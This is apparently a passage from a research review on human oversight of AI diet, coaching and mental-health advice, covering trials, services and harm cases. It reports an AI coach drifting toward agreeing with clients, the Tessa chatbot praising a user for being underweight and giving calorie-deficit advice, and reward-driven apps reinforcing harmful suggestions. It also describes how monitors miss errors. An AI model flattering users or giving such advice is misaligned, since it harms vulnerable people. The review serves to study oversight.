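5. *Review.* A primary care doctor opens a screen that shows the full conversation, the note and the message side by side. The doctor can edit the note and message, then either approve the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

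During the first three steps, a separate program checks every reply and can remove individual advice before the patient sees it. The doctor doesn't have to be present during the conversation and can review it later, so Vedadi and colleagues call this *asynchronous oversight*.

In this arrangement, the woman who wants to eat less salt would answer questions about her health before she received any recommendation. If she mentioned her kidney disease, the doctor would see it in the conversation and probably in the note, beside any plan to use a salt substitute. If the disease was undiagnosed, her answers could not reveal it, but the doctor could order a blood test before approving the plan. A chatbot with a disclaimer gives no doctor the chance to see her answers or order a test.

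Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career primary care doctors took histories by text under the same rule against individual advice, then wrote notes and draft messages. Doctors with at least five years' experience who had supervised colleagues reviewed the work of both g-AMIE and the clinicians, and independent physicians rated the results.

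g-AMIE did better than both groups of clinicians at taking histories, summarising cases and proposing diagnoses and plans. The final decisions after review were also better. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took the supervising doctors less time than full consultations had taken doctors in earlier research. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants outperformed the early-career doctors on many measures, perhaps because they had more experience on average and were more used to this kind of restricted interview.

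The researchers acknowledge that the experiment did not reproduce normal practice and probably underestimated the clinicians. Few doctors are used to interviewing a patient by text while withholding all advice, whereas the system was designed to do this.

The experiment also did not measure how well the supervising doctors catch errors. Good decisions after review may result from good drafts, careful reviewers or both. To separate them, the researchers would have had to plant errors in some notes and count how many the doctors corrected. One note in the test did not mention that the patient might need hospital care, and the raters' criteria treated an omission of this kind as falling short of the standard of care. To catch the omission, a supervising doctor would have had to think of hospital care without a prompt from the note, and the doctors in Biro's experiment often missed omissions.

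The arrangement suits a first consultation or a new meal plan better than daily coaching. If an app suggests a snack and a bedtime every day, a doctor would have to approve every suggestion tailored to a member, because each would count as individual advice. A service could instead ask a professional to approve a range of safe suggestions for each member, and withhold any suggestion outside that range until the professional had reviewed it.

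### Comparisons of AI and dietitian answers

Ayres, Nadery and Henfridsson (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-generated versus registered dietitian-authored nutrition responses*, collected 100 nutrition questions that dietitians had answered on public websites and put them to ChatGPT-4o in September 2024. Eight practising dietitians then rated the answers without knowing who had written them. Four rated ChatGPT's answers and four rated the dietitians'.

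ChatGPT's answers averaged 4.48 out of 5 for quality and 4.62 for empathy, while the dietitians' averaged 2.56 and 3.21. The raters scored 96% of the AI answers and 3% of the dietitians' at 4 or higher for quality. The dietitians' answers were somewhat easier to read, though both sets were harder to read than American health agencies recommend.

The gap is very large, but different people rated each set of answers. If the four people who rated the dietitians' answers were stricter, their strictness explains some of the gap. Each group of raters should have rated a mix of both sets. The quality score also combined clinical accuracy with clarity and usefulness, so a clear answer with a mistake could still score well. The questions covered common concerns and didn't include a patient's record.

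Such a comparison can suggest that ChatGPT writes good general answers, but it cannot show that a dietitian would catch a bad one, because nobody planted errors or asked the raters to correct anything. Answers could get high ratings because they were excellent or because the raters overlooked mistakes.

The result weakens one argument for human review, that a dietitian will improve whatever the software writes. If the AI answers were as good as they were rated, a dietitian who rewrote many of them could make them worse.

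### How far the results apply to dietitians and coaches

None of these experiments tested dietitians or health coaches with planted errors, so they provide no hit rate or false alarm rate for either profession. Such an experiment may exist, but figures from doctors and nurses cannot substitute for its results.

There are reasons to expect dietitians to do better. A diagnosis often requires choosing between several plausible explanations, but a dietitian who sees "potassium chloride" and "advanced kidney disease" on the same screen only needs to recall a familiar rule. Kidney diets are part of her profession, so she is more like the experienced physicians in the Columbia experiment than like the students. She may also have known the patient for months.

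Other differences suggest that dietitians may miss a larger share of errors than the participants in these experiments did. Many diets would be acceptable for the same patient, so a dietitian gets used to approving plans that she would not have written herself. That habit is sensible for breakfast menus, but it makes her more likely to approve a harmful ingredient that looks merely unusual. Errors are also probably rarer in real services. Wrong advice made up between 22% and 52% of what participants saw in Biro's, Dratsch's and Choudhury's experiments and in the flawed-advice group of Qazi's trial, and a service that made errors this often would soon lose its customers. Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

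Coaches may resemble the nurses or the laypeople more than the doctors, depending on their training. A coach with no clinical background might not know that potassium is dangerous in kidney disease. Asking for her opinion first would help her no more than it would help a layperson, but a rule that sent the case to a dietitian could help.

Written cases also differ from real work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised experiments have used fixed texts or structured tasks rather than advice that arrives during a consultation. A vignette usually contains the facts a participant needs, whereas a dietitian in a real consultation may have to ask for them, and a finished draft may make her less likely to ask.

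A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give dietitians 100 meal plans with the patients' records and plant a dangerous ingredient in two or three. They would tell one group that software wrote the plans and another that a colleague did, while a third group would write its own. Researchers should count the dangerous ingredients left in each group's plans and the times dietitians removed a salt substitute that would have benefited a patient with healthy kidneys.

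## Trials of coaching programmes with and without human coaches

Experiments with planted errors measure whether a person catches bad advice. To learn whether human involvement makes patients healthier, researchers have to follow patients through whole programmes, some with a human coach and some without.

Trials of coaching programmes with and without human coaches are rare. In *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI programmes for people at risk of diabetes and found only one randomised trial. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) compared an app that had no coach with the standard human-led course.

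### An app in place of a coach

The Diabetes Prevention Program is a year-long American course that helps people with prediabetes lose weight, eat better and exercise more. People with prediabetes have blood sugar that is above normal but too low for a diabetes diagnosis. Mathioudakis and colleagues enrolled 368 overweight or obese adults with prediabetes and randomly referred 185 to a human-led programme and 183 to the app. The trial ran in Baltimore and in Reading, Pennsylvania, from October 2021 to December 2024.

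People in the human-led group joined one of four officially recognised programmes. Trained lifestyle coaches taught them in groups by video, weekly for 16 sessions and then every two to four weeks.

The other group received an app called Sweetch and a digital scale that sent their weight to it. Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention*, the trial's protocol, describe how the app works:

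1. It collects data such as the user's weight, steps, sleep, location, calendar and logged meals.
2. It works out what might be holding the user back. A full calendar, for example, suggests a lack of opportunity to exercise.
3. It sends a message meant to deal with that obstacle, perhaps by proposing a goal or a plan.
4. It checks whether the user acted on the message, and adjusts later messages accordingly.

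This is reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and here the reward depends on the user's behaviour. Mathioudakis (2026), in *AI for Diabetes Prevention*, notes that the app used no generative AI or language model. Users could not hold a conversation with it, so the result may not apply to coaching by a chatbot.

Participants in the programme without a human coach still had some human contact. The company's staff helped with technical problems and tried up to five times to register each person. Research coordinators saw everyone at the start and after six and 12 months, and participants continued to see their own doctors. Both groups received small payments for attending these visits and for wearing an activity monitor one week a month. But the researchers did not encourage anyone to use either programme after the referral.

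### What the trial found

To meet the trial's main composite outcome, people had to keep their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, below 6.5% throughout. By 12 months they also had to meet at least one of three targets: losing 5% of their weight, losing 4% while exercising for at least 150 minutes a week, or lowering their HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points.

| | App | Human-led programme |
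|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Reached the composite outcome | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of their weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and exercised for 150 minutes a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points* | 26.9% | 26.9% |

*Among the 130 people in each group whose HbA1c was in the prediabetes range at the start.

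This was a *noninferiority* trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Mathioudakis and colleagues set the margin at 15 percentage points. The app's success rate was 0.2 points lower than the human-led programme's, and the lower limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the difference was 8.2 points lower. Because that limit was within the 15-point margin, the app met the criterion for noninferiority.

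The margin was so wide that if 32% of people succeed with a coach, an app with a true success rate of 18% would fall within it, despite helping little more than half as many people. The result was much better than the margin required, but it is still compatible with an app that helps about a quarter fewer people than the coaches. In a Consultant360 interview, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Coaching in Diabetes Prevention*, Mathioudakis says the trial was not designed to prove the two programmes equivalent, though he expects a larger one would do so.

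The trial also had no group without a programme, so it cannot show how many people would have succeeded anyway. Some probably would have, because a 0.2-point fall in HbA1c is small. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes a six-month trial of Alive-PD, a different automated programme, in which average HbA1c fell by 0.26 points in people who used the programme and by 0.18 points in people who received only their usual care. Automated coaching therefore seems to have some effect, but less than the fall among users alone would suggest.

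If neither programme in the trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues had much effect, they would have similar results whatever the coaches contributed. The weight results are some reassurance, because the 20% of people in the human-led group who lost 5% of their weight was not unusually low. Patient Care Online's *AI Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Intervention Matches Human Coaching in Landmark Trial* gives a range of 13.5% to 35.5% for ordinary community programmes.

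### Easier to start, but less liked

The app's clearest advantage was that people didn't have to wait for a class to start. EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*, a news report on a 2026 follow-up by Lalani and other members of the team, gives typical waits of 11 days for the app and 26 for the human-led programme. The trial may have understated this advantage. The researchers delayed the app by about a week to measure how active people were beforehand, and they stopped enrolling people when no class was due to start within 30 days. They also paid for the classes. In ordinary practice, only about 35% of people referred to a human-led programme take part.

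More people started and completed the app programme than the coached one, but no more of them succeeded. Assuming everyone who succeeded had at least started their programme, 34% of starters succeeded with the app and 39% with a coach. A coach may therefore help each participant slightly more, while the app compensates because more people start it. But the gap could easily be due to chance, and people who managed to fit in a weekly class may have been more determined to begin with.

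Participants liked the human-led programme better. EMJ reports that it scored higher than the app in every area of a 30-item questionnaire, and that its lowest score was above the app's highest. After 12 months, 46.5% of the app group said they would have preferred a human coach, and 31.5% of the human-led group would have preferred the app. Each group was judging an alternative it had not tried, but the second figure is still a reason not to assume that everyone wants a human coach.

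Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026), in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, examined how 151 people in the app group used the app. They typically opened it on 98 of about 330 days, and less often as the year went on. Those who used it most had 2.6 times the odds of reaching the composite outcome as those who used it least. This does not show that app use caused their success, because motivated people may both open an app more and lose more weight, and early success may encourage people to keep using it. Older people used the app more, but people with a higher body mass index, who are at greater risk, used it less.

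The app's adaptive messages were meant to do some of a coach's work, but only 29% of the 128 survey respondents agreed that they had helped. Half said that the scale had helped, and almost as many credited the weight and activity tracking. The app may have matched the coaches mainly by making it easy for people to monitor their weight. A study in rural India by Ekwunife and colleagues also suggests that personalised messages add little. About 1,000 adults received two WhatsApp messages a week for six months, either personalised by AI or the same for everyone. Personalisation made no difference to body mass index or exercise, though the researchers did not assign people to the two kinds of message at random.

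### Adding a language model or an AI companion

A chatbot that can talk might motivate people better than an app that only sends messages. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, tested this over seven weeks in 2024. One group used a rule-based chatbot that read their food diaries and reported back in fixed phrases, for example on how many calories they had eaten. For a second group, a language model reworded the chatbot's messages to make them more varied. A third group had the reworded messages and a counselling feature, also based on a language model, for problems such as eating under stress. This feature restated the problem, asked whether it had understood, offered comfort and a more positive view of the situation, and then asked permission to make a suggestion.

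Eighty-one people completed the trial. The language-model features did not reliably bring them closer to their dietary goals, improve their mood or keep them engaged. Li and colleagues made 33 comparisons between pairs of groups, and two were statistically significant, about as many as would be expected by chance. People with the counselling feature used the chatbot on more days than people with the basic version, but the chatbot also prompted them to try that feature every Friday. In a separate test before the trial, 20 people preferred the reworded messages about 65% of the time, so preference for the wording did not reliably predict its effect.

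The trial was too small and short to rule out a modest benefit. The model was also small by today's standards, and its counselling did not use the food diary, so much of the advice was generic. The trial tested the value of fluent language, and it cannot show what a human coach would add because no group had one.

*When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people as exercise partners rather than as coaches. Over six months, 280 people exercised alone, with a human partner or with a partner based on a language model, which appeared as either a human figure or a cyborg. Human partners gave people a stronger sense of being with someone, although the researchers had expected the AI partners to do so. The AI partners encouraged people more steadily and were more reliable at forming a working alliance, meaning a bond built around the task. Human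 partners motivated people through real comparison and accountability. The researchers therefore suggest combining human and AI partners.

### Motivating people and checking for danger

A human coach can do two quite different jobs. She can motivate people to keep going when they would rather stop, and she can check for safety by noticing when advice is dangerous for a particular person and stepping in. For example, a coach is motivating when she calls every Sunday to ask about the week's walks, and checking for safety when she hears that a member has chest pain on hills, tells him to stop and sends him to a doctor.

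A person can be good at motivating members and bad at checking their plans, or the reverse. Motivating depends on warmth, regular contact and some accountability, all of which an exercise partner with no medical knowledge can provide. Checking depends on the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, especially knowledge of the risk and the power to act on it. A dietitian who never speaks to members may still be excellent at checking their plans.

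The diabetes prevention trial mainly tested motivation. Weight, exercise and HbA1c depend largely on whether people keep to sensible habits, and the app did about as well as the coaches on all three. The trial did not test what happens when nobody checks for safety, because people outside both programmes were doing those checks.

Much of this checking took place before anyone received advice. Abusamaan and colleagues list exclusions for unstable heart disease, eating disorders, dementia, pregnancy, dialysis and many other conditions. They also used a questionnaire to screen for heart problems that could make exercise unsafe. Such screening controls a system by limiting where it operates, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest. If a company offered the same app to anyone who downloaded it, users would not have this protection unless the company added its own screening.

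Participants were expected to report any harm to the trial coordinators, mostly at the six-month and 12-month visits. The coordinators graded each event from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). They had to call or text the lead investigator immediately about any event of grade 4 or 5, and the investigator judged whether the programme might have caused it. Five severe events that were probably related to a programme would have triggered a report to the ethics board, the funder and a separate safety board, which had three independent members and met at least once a year. This system could have caught a pattern of injuries, but it could seldom have prevented one, because a coordinator might learn of a problem months after it began.

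Software that learns only to motivate could even give dangerous advice more often. Suppose a coaching app suggests a potassium-based salt substitute to the woman with kidney disease, and she buys it. If the app is rewarded when users act on its messages, her purchase will count as a success, and the app may send her similar messages. Nothing in her behaviour would show that the advice was wrong.

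Li and colleagues restricted their chatbot for safety reasons, so it did not offer the meal recommendations that participants asked for. They also believed that a trial of a chatbot able to answer any question would have been too dangerous to be allowed. General chatbots already answer such questions for the public, so the tools with the fewest restrictions are also the hardest to test in a trial.

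### A trial that would separate the two jobs

None of these trials varied the amount of human support within a single programme. Mathioudakis and colleagues replaced a live group class with an app, which changed the schedule, the contact with other members and the tracking tools as well as the coach. Their result therefore does not show whether an app with a monthly call from a coach would do better than the class or the app alone. This matters because most digital diabetes prevention programmes include some human coaching. Ekwunife and colleagues conclude that AI programmes may supplement the standard ones but that the evidence does not support replacing them.

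A better trial would give everyone the same app and assign people at random to one of four groups:

| | No safety reviewer | Safety reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **No motivating coach** | App alone | App and reviewer |
| **Motivating coach** | App and coach | App, coach and reviewer |

The coach would call members to encourage them but would not see the app's advice. The reviewer would check the advice against each member's medical record and would speak to the member only to correct a mistake. Researchers could measure the coach's effect on weight and exercise, and the reviewer's effect on the number of unsafe recommendations that reached members. If the coach added little and the reviewer caught many errors, a service could keep the reviewer and drop the coach.

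Counting unsafe recommendations instead of injuries would also keep the trial to a manageable size, since most unsafe advice never injures anyone.

### Why equal averages say little about rare harm

If an app's advice seriously harms one user in a thousand each year, there is an 83% chance that none of 183 people who use it for a year will be harmed. By the same rule of thumb as for random audits, finding no cases in a group of that size would show only that the true rate is probably below 1.6%, or one in 61. MobiHealthNews' *Johns Hopkins study* reports that no injuries or emergency visits were linked to the Sweetch app in an earlier pilot. The pilot had 55 participants, so that result is compatible with harm to about one user in 20.

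If an event affects one in a thousand app users, a trial would need about 3,000 people in the app group for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and a single case would not show that the app caused it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an app raised the rate from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group. Such rare events still matter when many people use an app. About 98 million American adults have prediabetes, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025). If a million of them used an app that harmed one in a thousand, it would harm 1,000 people a year.

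If one of the 183 people were harmed, the success rate would fall by at most about half a percentage point. Someone who lost 5% of their weight because they were ill or starving themselves could count as a success. A dangerous rise in potassium would not show up in any of the three targets, because it would not measurably change weight or HbA1c in the trial.

The people most at risk are the least likely to appear in the results. The exclusions removed many of them at the start. Patient Care Online notes that the participants were motivated volunteers, many well educated and already active. It also reports 85.1% retention, which means about 55 people dropped out or were lost to follow-up. The coordinators relied mainly on visits to hear about harm, so they were least likely to hear about it from people who had stopped coming.

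## Services in use and reported cases of harm

Trials are too small to detect rare harm, so evidence about it has to come from other sources. Services that already advise many people have records of the advice their tools gave, and doctors and journalists have described some of the cases in which people were harmed.

### Grow Therapy's AI coach

One of the most detailed accounts of oversight in a working service comes from Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians and offers its clients an AI coach between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations with the coach over ten months, or almost 1,200 a day. The company decided against having a clinician approve every reply, because people are poor at watching for rare errors and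 the delay would make the coach much less useful. Clinicians instead monitor the service, an arrangement known as being "on the loop", and the oversight has three layers.

The first layer consists of limits and tests. Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which tell it to help clients reflect and practise skills. It must not diagnose, recommend medicines, change a treatment plan or handle a crisis, and it refers clients to their therapist for these. The company tests each new version in simulated conversations before release. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they are taking more of a medicine than prescribed. A separate language model scores the coach's replies, and the team compares a sample of its scores with human ratings. Therapists also tried the coach before launch, and an outside firm tested its security.

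The second layer works during the conversation, when another language model checks each message from the client for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, violence from a partner or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the coach asks whether the client is safe and suggests sources of help. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line number and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and switch the coach off for one client or for all of them. This gives them the power that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer, and they usually know the client.

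The third layer is review after the conversation. A language model scores every conversation for qualities such as safety and empathy, and psychologists and clinical social workers read a selection. They give priority to conversations that set off a safety alert, read low-scoring and unusually long ones more often, and add a random sample of the rest. They can then get the coach changed for later users.

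Scult and colleagues describe two changes that resulted from this review. Reviewers found that the software was interrupting people with symptoms of panic and sending them to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted its thresholds. They also found that the coach agreed too readily with clients who complained about other people. It retained so much of the earlier conversation that its replies gradually shifted toward the client's view, so the company shortened its memory. This fault developed over many turns and would not have been visible in a single supportive reply. A diet coach could similarly come to agree with a member who wanted to eat less and less.

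### How much Grow Therapy's review catches

Scult and colleagues say that adjusting the thresholds reduced false alerts without weakening the detection of real danger, but they give no figures, so readers cannot check whether detection also declined.

Reviewers judged flagged conversations to be of low quality about four times as often as unflagged ones, which is the only figure on triage. Flagging is therefore much better than choosing conversations at random, but this ratio does not show what share of the poor conversations the software catches. If it flagged 10% of conversations, and those the reviewers read were typical, the flagged group would contain only 31% of the poor ones. To capture half of them, the software would have to flag 20% of conversations, or about 230 a day. Scult and colleagues do not report what share it flagged, how many conversations the clinicians read or how many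 harmful replies they missed.

Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. These ties are a reason for caution about claims of success, such as the finding that clients' language became more hopeful in 61.9% of conversations. The company's own software scored the language, and there was no comparison group. The ties give less reason to doubt the authors' description of who does what.

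A diet service would need to adapt the second layer so that the monitor compares the coach's reply with the member's medical record before the member reads it. The current monitoring model checks what the client writes for signs of danger, and a calm question about salt contains none. If the woman with kidney disease asked that question, the conversation would continue and nobody would receive an alert.

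### Omada's dietitians and coaches

Companies that advise on diet and activity differ in who can check the advice given to a particular person.

| Service | Who can check | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow Therapy | Therapist, review team | During or after the conversation | Switch the coach off, get it changed |
| Omada | Coach, dietitians | After the answer | Contact the member, get the chatbot changed |
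| Google Health Coach | User | On reading the answer | Ignore the advice, hide the coach |
| ChatGPT | User | On reading the answer | Ignore the advice, ask a professional |

Omada Health runs programmes for people with obesity, diabetes, high blood pressure and similar conditions, and had more than a million members in 2026. Its chatbot, OmadaSpark, has answered members' questions about food since 2025. In *How Omada Health scaled patient care by fine-tuning Llama models*, a post co-written by one of the company's product managers, Kavi reports that members now get answers to nutrition questions in seconds instead of days. Quick answers are useful when someone is preparing food, but members can also act on them before any coach has seen them.

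Registered dietitians check the chatbot's answers for accuracy and safety. The company also queues answers that members have voted up or down and uses them to decide how to change the model. Votes can help identify confusing or unhelpful answers, but they are much less likely to catch advice to use a salt substitute containing potassium, because a woman who does not know that potassium is dangerous for her has no reason to vote against it.

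Coaches receive summaries of members' conversations with the chatbot and can also read the full transcripts, which Omada Health makes available in case coaches "would find it helpful". A coach could write to the woman and tell her not to use the substitute, but would learn of the danger only if the summary mentioned potassium or the coach opened the right transcript. Omada Health's *Omada’s New Food Experience* (2025) also mentions "active audits" and a way to refer members to their care team, but gives no audit rate and does not explain what leads to a referral.

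The same article says that OmadaSpark can suggest foods that help members with high blood pressure limit sodium, which is close to the woman's question. The chatbot considers a member's programme, age, allergies, dietary preferences and messages, along with some details of their health history, which may or may not include kidney disease. According to Kavi, it does not give information about a person's own medical situation, such as their latest blood glucose result. That limit might not stop it from recommending a salt substitute, which sounds like general education about food.

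Omada Health also limits who can take part. Under its *Clinical Eligibility Criteria*, a member whose condition changes so that they meet an exclusion criterion may have to stop or get clearance from their own doctor. This protects members only if someone learns of the change.

### Google's evaluators

Google released its Health Coach to paying subscribers in May 2026, after a public preview. *Google's plan to win the AI health race?* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the coach writes weekly fitness plans, summarises medical records that users choose to share and answers questions about their data. Google says the product is not for medical use and does not replace doctors.

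Google says generalists and experts in fields such as fitness, sleep and family medicine spent more than 100,000 hours evaluating its personal health coach. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* refers to more than a million human annotations and a panel of outside health experts. The evaluators judge safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation. But they score answers rather than supervise users, and even if evaluation continues after release, these figures are not evidence that anyone checks the advice given to a particular user before the user follows it.

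*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental system built at Google with three parts. One analyses data from wearables, another interprets the data using medical knowledge and the user's records, and the third acts as a coach. A further program decides which parts should handle a question and combines their work. The team ran ten evaluations with more than 7,000 human annotations, which took experts 559 hours and ordinary users 561.

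The evaluations varied in how much they relied on people. Software marked the system's answers to 2,145 multiple-choice questions on medical knowledge. Physicians judged how well it interpreted the data of 30 test personas, and health coaches judged the complete system's conversations about 50 personas. The coaches spent 270 hours on 750 ratings, or about 22 minutes on each. At that rate, clinicians would need about 127,000 hours to review every conversation at Grow Therapy. Evaluators can be this thorough because they examine a small sample, but 50 personas cannot cover every combination of illness, medicine and question that real users bring.

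Heydari and colleagues state that their system is a research construct, not a description of any product. In its announcement of the coach's preview, Google nevertheless recommends the paper to readers who want to know how the company is building the coach. The evaluation may have informed the product, but its results do not show how safe the product is.

Once the coach is in use, the user has the most direct control over it. TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach* reports that Google added the option to hide the coach after many users asked for it. People will hide the coach if it annoys them, but they are unlikely to be annoyed by plausible advice about salt.

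### What OpenAI asks of ChatGPT's users

OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the company said its terms prohibit using ChatGPT to treat any health condition. It also said that its safety teams work to reduce risks and that it has trained its systems to encourage people to seek professional guidance.

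*Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan* examined 360 answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Twenty-four answers did not advise the user to follow a professional's guidance. Of these, 22 concerned obesity or constipation, for which people might already see little need for a doctor.

OpenAI also offers ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for clinicians and other professionals. Its terms, as quoted in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, require professionals to verify its information and not to rely mainly on its output when making decisions about a patient. A clinician who lacks the patient's record, or the time to read it, could be blamed for an error they had little chance of catching, a position Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

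### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital detained him for psychiatric care. A blood test had shown an unusual combination of a normal sodium level and a chloride level of 126, against a normal maximum of 108. Bromide can produce a falsely high chloride reading, and after consulting poison specialists the doctors suspected bromide poisoning. His bromide level was more than 230 times the upper reference limit. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

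As he improved, he explained what he had done. He had read about the harms of table salt and was surprised to find advice only about reducing sodium. Having studied nutrition at college, he decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

Nobody has a record of the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so what it told him is uncertain. He remembered reading that bromide could replace chloride, but his doctors think this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The Jerusalem Post reported as fact that ChatGPT had suggested the swap to the man, which the doctors could not establish.

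The case is also weak evidence of automation bias. The man already had a theory about chloride and may have used the chatbot to find a way to act on it. He might have reached the same idea through a search engine. He had some reason for doubt, since he had studied nutrition and had found nothing that recommended removing chloride, but nobody knows how much his trust in the chatbot contributed.

A person could have intervened at several points. A dietitian or pharmacist asked about replacing chloride would probably have asked what the replacement was for, and the seller of the bromide might have asked too. Over the following months, the man developed acne, tiredness, insomnia, unsteadiness and severe thirst. A doctor who saw him then and asked about changes to his diet could have stopped the poisoning before he became psychotic. In the emergency department, he did not at first report taking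 any medicines or supplements. He may not have thought of a salt replacement as either, so a direct question about what he put on his food might have revealed more.

This case also began with a wish to avoid table salt, but bromide would have been easier for a developer to deal with than potassium. Nobody should season food with sodium bromide, so a tool can warn every user against it, whereas safe advice about potassium requires information about the user's kidneys.

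### The eating-disorder charity and its chatbot

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, told its helpline volunteers in March 2023 that the helpline would close after more than 20 years. It would expand its use of a chatbot called Tessa. Fortune (2023) reported that Tessa was due to replace the helpline's staff on 1 June. CBS News noted that the decision came after the staff voted to unionise. NEDA later said the closure and the chatbot were separate decisions, and that it had not meant to suggest that Tessa could offer the same human connection. On 30 May it took Tessa down because the chatbot had been giving dieting advice.

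Tessa was closely supervised at first. Its designers intended it to help prevent eating disorders in young women at risk, and they wrote its replies in advance. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) report that seven team members read its transcripts every month from December 2019 to May 2020. The transcripts included 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. Tessa asked one user when she had felt best about her body, and she answered that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa praised her for recognising a moment of confidence.

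The team replaced automatic praise of this kind with more neutral replies. They could edit the script without waiting for the software supplier. In the transcripts from 10 March 2020 onwards, they found only a few minor errors. The review took at most 60 hours over six months, which left less than a second and a half for each line, so they may have missed some errors.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that the chatbot Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it also used an AI algorithm, and cites its inappropriate replies as evidence. But Chan and colleagues report that the misplaced praise was scripted, and that the algorithm, which detected whether a comment was positive or negative, was part of the remedy. A chatbot with prewritten replies can't improvise advice, but it can still give the wrong reply to a comment that nobody foresaw.

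Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa for NEDA free of charge, added a feature that generated new answers to users' questions. Cass's founder says NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive says nobody told the charity and that it would not have approved.

In October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder organisation complained that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. The wording soon disappeared. Cass says the wording was part of the prewritten script, but a leader of the original research team denies that her team wrote it. Cass also says it corrected an answer from the new feature in early 2023, after NEDA reported it. NEDA's chief executive says she does not know which incident this was.

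In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people with eating disorders. It went on to tell her she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell pointed out that a focus on losing weight feeds an eating disorder, even if the advice might sound harmless to most people. NEDA disabled Tessa less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

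NEDA had the power to stop the chatbot but, if its account is right, did not know what it was running. Cass knew about the new feature, but the eating-disorder specialists were better able to judge its answers. A contract that required their approval before any such change would have given them the chance to test it. The October complaint led to the removal of one piece of advice, but NEDA could also have asked what else had changed and resumed the monthly reading of transcripts. Before promoting Tessa as the helpline closed, NEDA could have asked the helpline's staff to try it, since any of them might have thought of Maxwell's opening question.

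Earlier evidence that Tessa worked did not protect its users. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* notes that Tessa had proved effective in a randomised trial. However, the researchers had tested the scripted version, so the results did not cover the chatbot people were using after Cass added generated answers. The researchers had also excluded women who already had an eating disorder and referred them elsewhere, but a charity that promotes a chatbot while closing its helpline can expect people with eating disorders to use it.

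### Why cases cannot give a rate

A case report can show that a harm is possible, and sometimes how it happened, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions or how many followed a dangerous answer. If ChatGPT's health advice seriously harmed one in a million of its weekly health users, it would harm 230 people every week. One published poisoning is consistent with that rate, but also with a rate thousands of times lower.

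Published cases are not typical. Doctors wrote about bromide poisoning because they now seldom see it. High potassium in someone with kidney disease is a familiar problem, so a doctor might treat it without asking where the patient got the idea of using a salt substitute. Harm from more ordinary advice could therefore be more common but produce fewer reports. The people who exposed Tessa's errors were specialists who could recognise bad advice. It is not known how many ordinary users received similar advice or what they did with it.

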